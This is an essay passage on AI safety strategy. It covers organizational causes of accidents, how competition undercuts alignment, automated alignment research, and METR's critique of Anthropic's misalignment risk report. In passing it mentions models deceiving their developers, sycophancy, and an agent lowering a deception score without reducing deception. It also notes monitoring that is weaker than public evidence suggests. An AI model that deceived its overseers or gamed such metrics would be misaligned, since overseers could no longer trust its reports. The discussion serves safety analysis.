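Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent argument for a sociotechnical approach in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title refers to Ralph Nader's book on car safety and to "area under the curve", a common measure of model performance. They argue that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed, and that most AI safety methods, including alignment training and benchmarks, test or improve parts of a system. They add that the organizational conditions behind earlier disasters also exist at technology companies. They conclude that better models can't make AI safe unless the organizations that build and use them also change.

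They support the third premise with six recurring conditions: poor perception of risk, bad incentives, constant time pressure, suppression of bad news, too much trust in reliable parts, and a habit of blaming operators. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly, and the risk department responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

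An AI example supports the first two premises. American hospitals used a model to find patients who needed extra care. Its developers had expressed concern about bias, but they used past healthcare costs to measure how sick people were. Because Black patients spend less on care for equivalent conditions, the model underestimated their needs. Testing how accurately it predicted costs would not have revealed this problem. The problem resembles the framing trap that Selbst and colleagues described.

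The Columbia investigation also shows how a safety measurement can mislead. Between October 2000 and early April 2003, inspectors at Kennedy Space Center carried out 141,127 inspections in which they could have rejected a contractor's work, and they recorded 20 rejections, or 0.014%. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board did not take the low rate as a sign of nearly perfect work, because managers had encouraged inspectors to let contractors correct mistakes without recording them. An AI company could likewise report an excellent safety score because its staff had learned to leave some problems unrecorded.

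These cases make the conclusion plausible, but Kroll and colleagues chose them because they ended badly, and don't examine how often the six conditions also occur at organizations that avoided disaster. They qualify some of their remedies, noting that experiments with appointed devil's advocates have found little benefit when the disagreement isn't sincere. They also treat the value of documentation as an open question, because paperwork can become a ritual.

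Their best positive example is site reliability engineering, the practice that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Managers agree in advance on how much failure they will accept. A service that must work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it exceeds this "error budget", engineers can delay new features until it is more reliable. Executives can usually overrule them, but the company deliberately makes that difficult and requires a review afterward.

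The arrangement gives engineers power because the company accepted the limit before anyone wanted to launch a particular product. Kroll and colleagues admit that the arrangement depends on leaders who value a reputation for reliability. When safety conflicts with even a company's long-term interests, they want regulation or other outside pressure.

But an institution can't adopt a technique that doesn't exist, which limits how far the example applies to AI. Anyone can count the minutes a website is down, but no company can yet count the times a capable model has successfully deceived it. A safety board with a veto could refuse to release such a model without knowing how to repair it. But without a trustworthy test for when to refuse, the board would have to either block every release or guess, and designing that test is technical research.

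Much of the disagreement is about who should be in charge. Kroll and colleagues write that their argument "is about jurisdiction", in language close to Abbott's. They object that society turns to elite developers to solve problems their own products create. They think technical remedies remain popular partly because they are easy to evaluate numerically. They also reject questions about risk from AI itself and from hypothetical future systems.

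This last step goes too far. It would be a mistake to neglect organizations, but also to exclude a possible failure because the people who worry about it belong to a different field. Excluding it also makes cooperation harder between safety and ethics researchers, who already write mostly separately. The argument's own account of complex systems gives a reason to study failures that have not happened yet, since designers usually discover dangerous interactions too late.

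### Alignment with costs and competitors

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Montreal, takes a middle position. He regards alignment as a real technical problem but argues that solving it would not remove the problems of cost and competition. An alignment method might make a model slower, more expensive or less capable, and a company that used it could then lose customers to one that didn't.

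Suppose five companies train the most capable models, and a reliable alignment method would add 20% to their costs. Four adopt it, and the fifth skips it and charges less. If one misaligned model can cause a disaster, safety depends on the company that does the least, which makes this a weakest-effort problem in Varian's sense. A law that binds all five would therefore probably do more than another grant to the best laboratory.

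Technical research could still help with the competition. If engineers reduced the extra cost from 20% to 1%, the fifth company would have much less to gain by refusing, and lawmakers would face less opposition to a rule. Some safety methods earn back their cost, as training on human feedback did by making chatbots more useful. A funder who accepts Krueger's position therefore has reason to support research into making safety methods cheaper as well as legal work on requiring them.

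The position assumes that a method will exist and that regulators will be able to tell who is using it. Lawyers can't write a precise requirement for a method nobody has invented, but they can start on rules that will be needed anyway, such as access for inspectors and protection for employees who report problems. These take years to establish, so waiting for the technical solution could leave too little time.

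### Cheaper technical research

AI systems may soon change how much technical work costs. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

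Models have been much worse at judging which research is worth doing. For *TASTE*, also from August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

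If both findings hold for larger models, narrowly technical work will become cheap sooner than choosing problems will. In the earlier example of a good fix with poor adoption, research was slightly better value when a step of adoption cost twice as much as a step of research. If AI agents cut the cost of the research step from $10 million to $1 million, research would be far better value, but it still couldn't bring exposure below 50% on its own.

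Cheaper research could therefore make organizational and legal work more important once funders had paid for the technical work. A safety team might also need fewer people to run experiments and more who can judge whether an experiment matters or persuade a company to use the result.

This may not happen smoothly, because the agents worked on small models and on failures that someone had already defined and measured. Christiano's worry also applies to them, since an agent rewarded for lowering a deception score might find a method that lowers the score without reducing deception. The failures that funders fear most are the hardest to measure, so the cost of studying them may not fall nearly as much.

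### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On October 20, 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's conclusion that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

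METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. This supports both sides of the debate. Anthropic had staff, procedures and a published report, but none of these could replace a reliable way to detect misalignment. Yet it took an independent organization to point out how much of the reassurance depended on the models' limited capabilities, which Anthropic and its competitors are working to extend.

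METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Technical research can produce better detection methods, but a company also has to let outsiders see the evidence, either voluntarily or because a law requires it.
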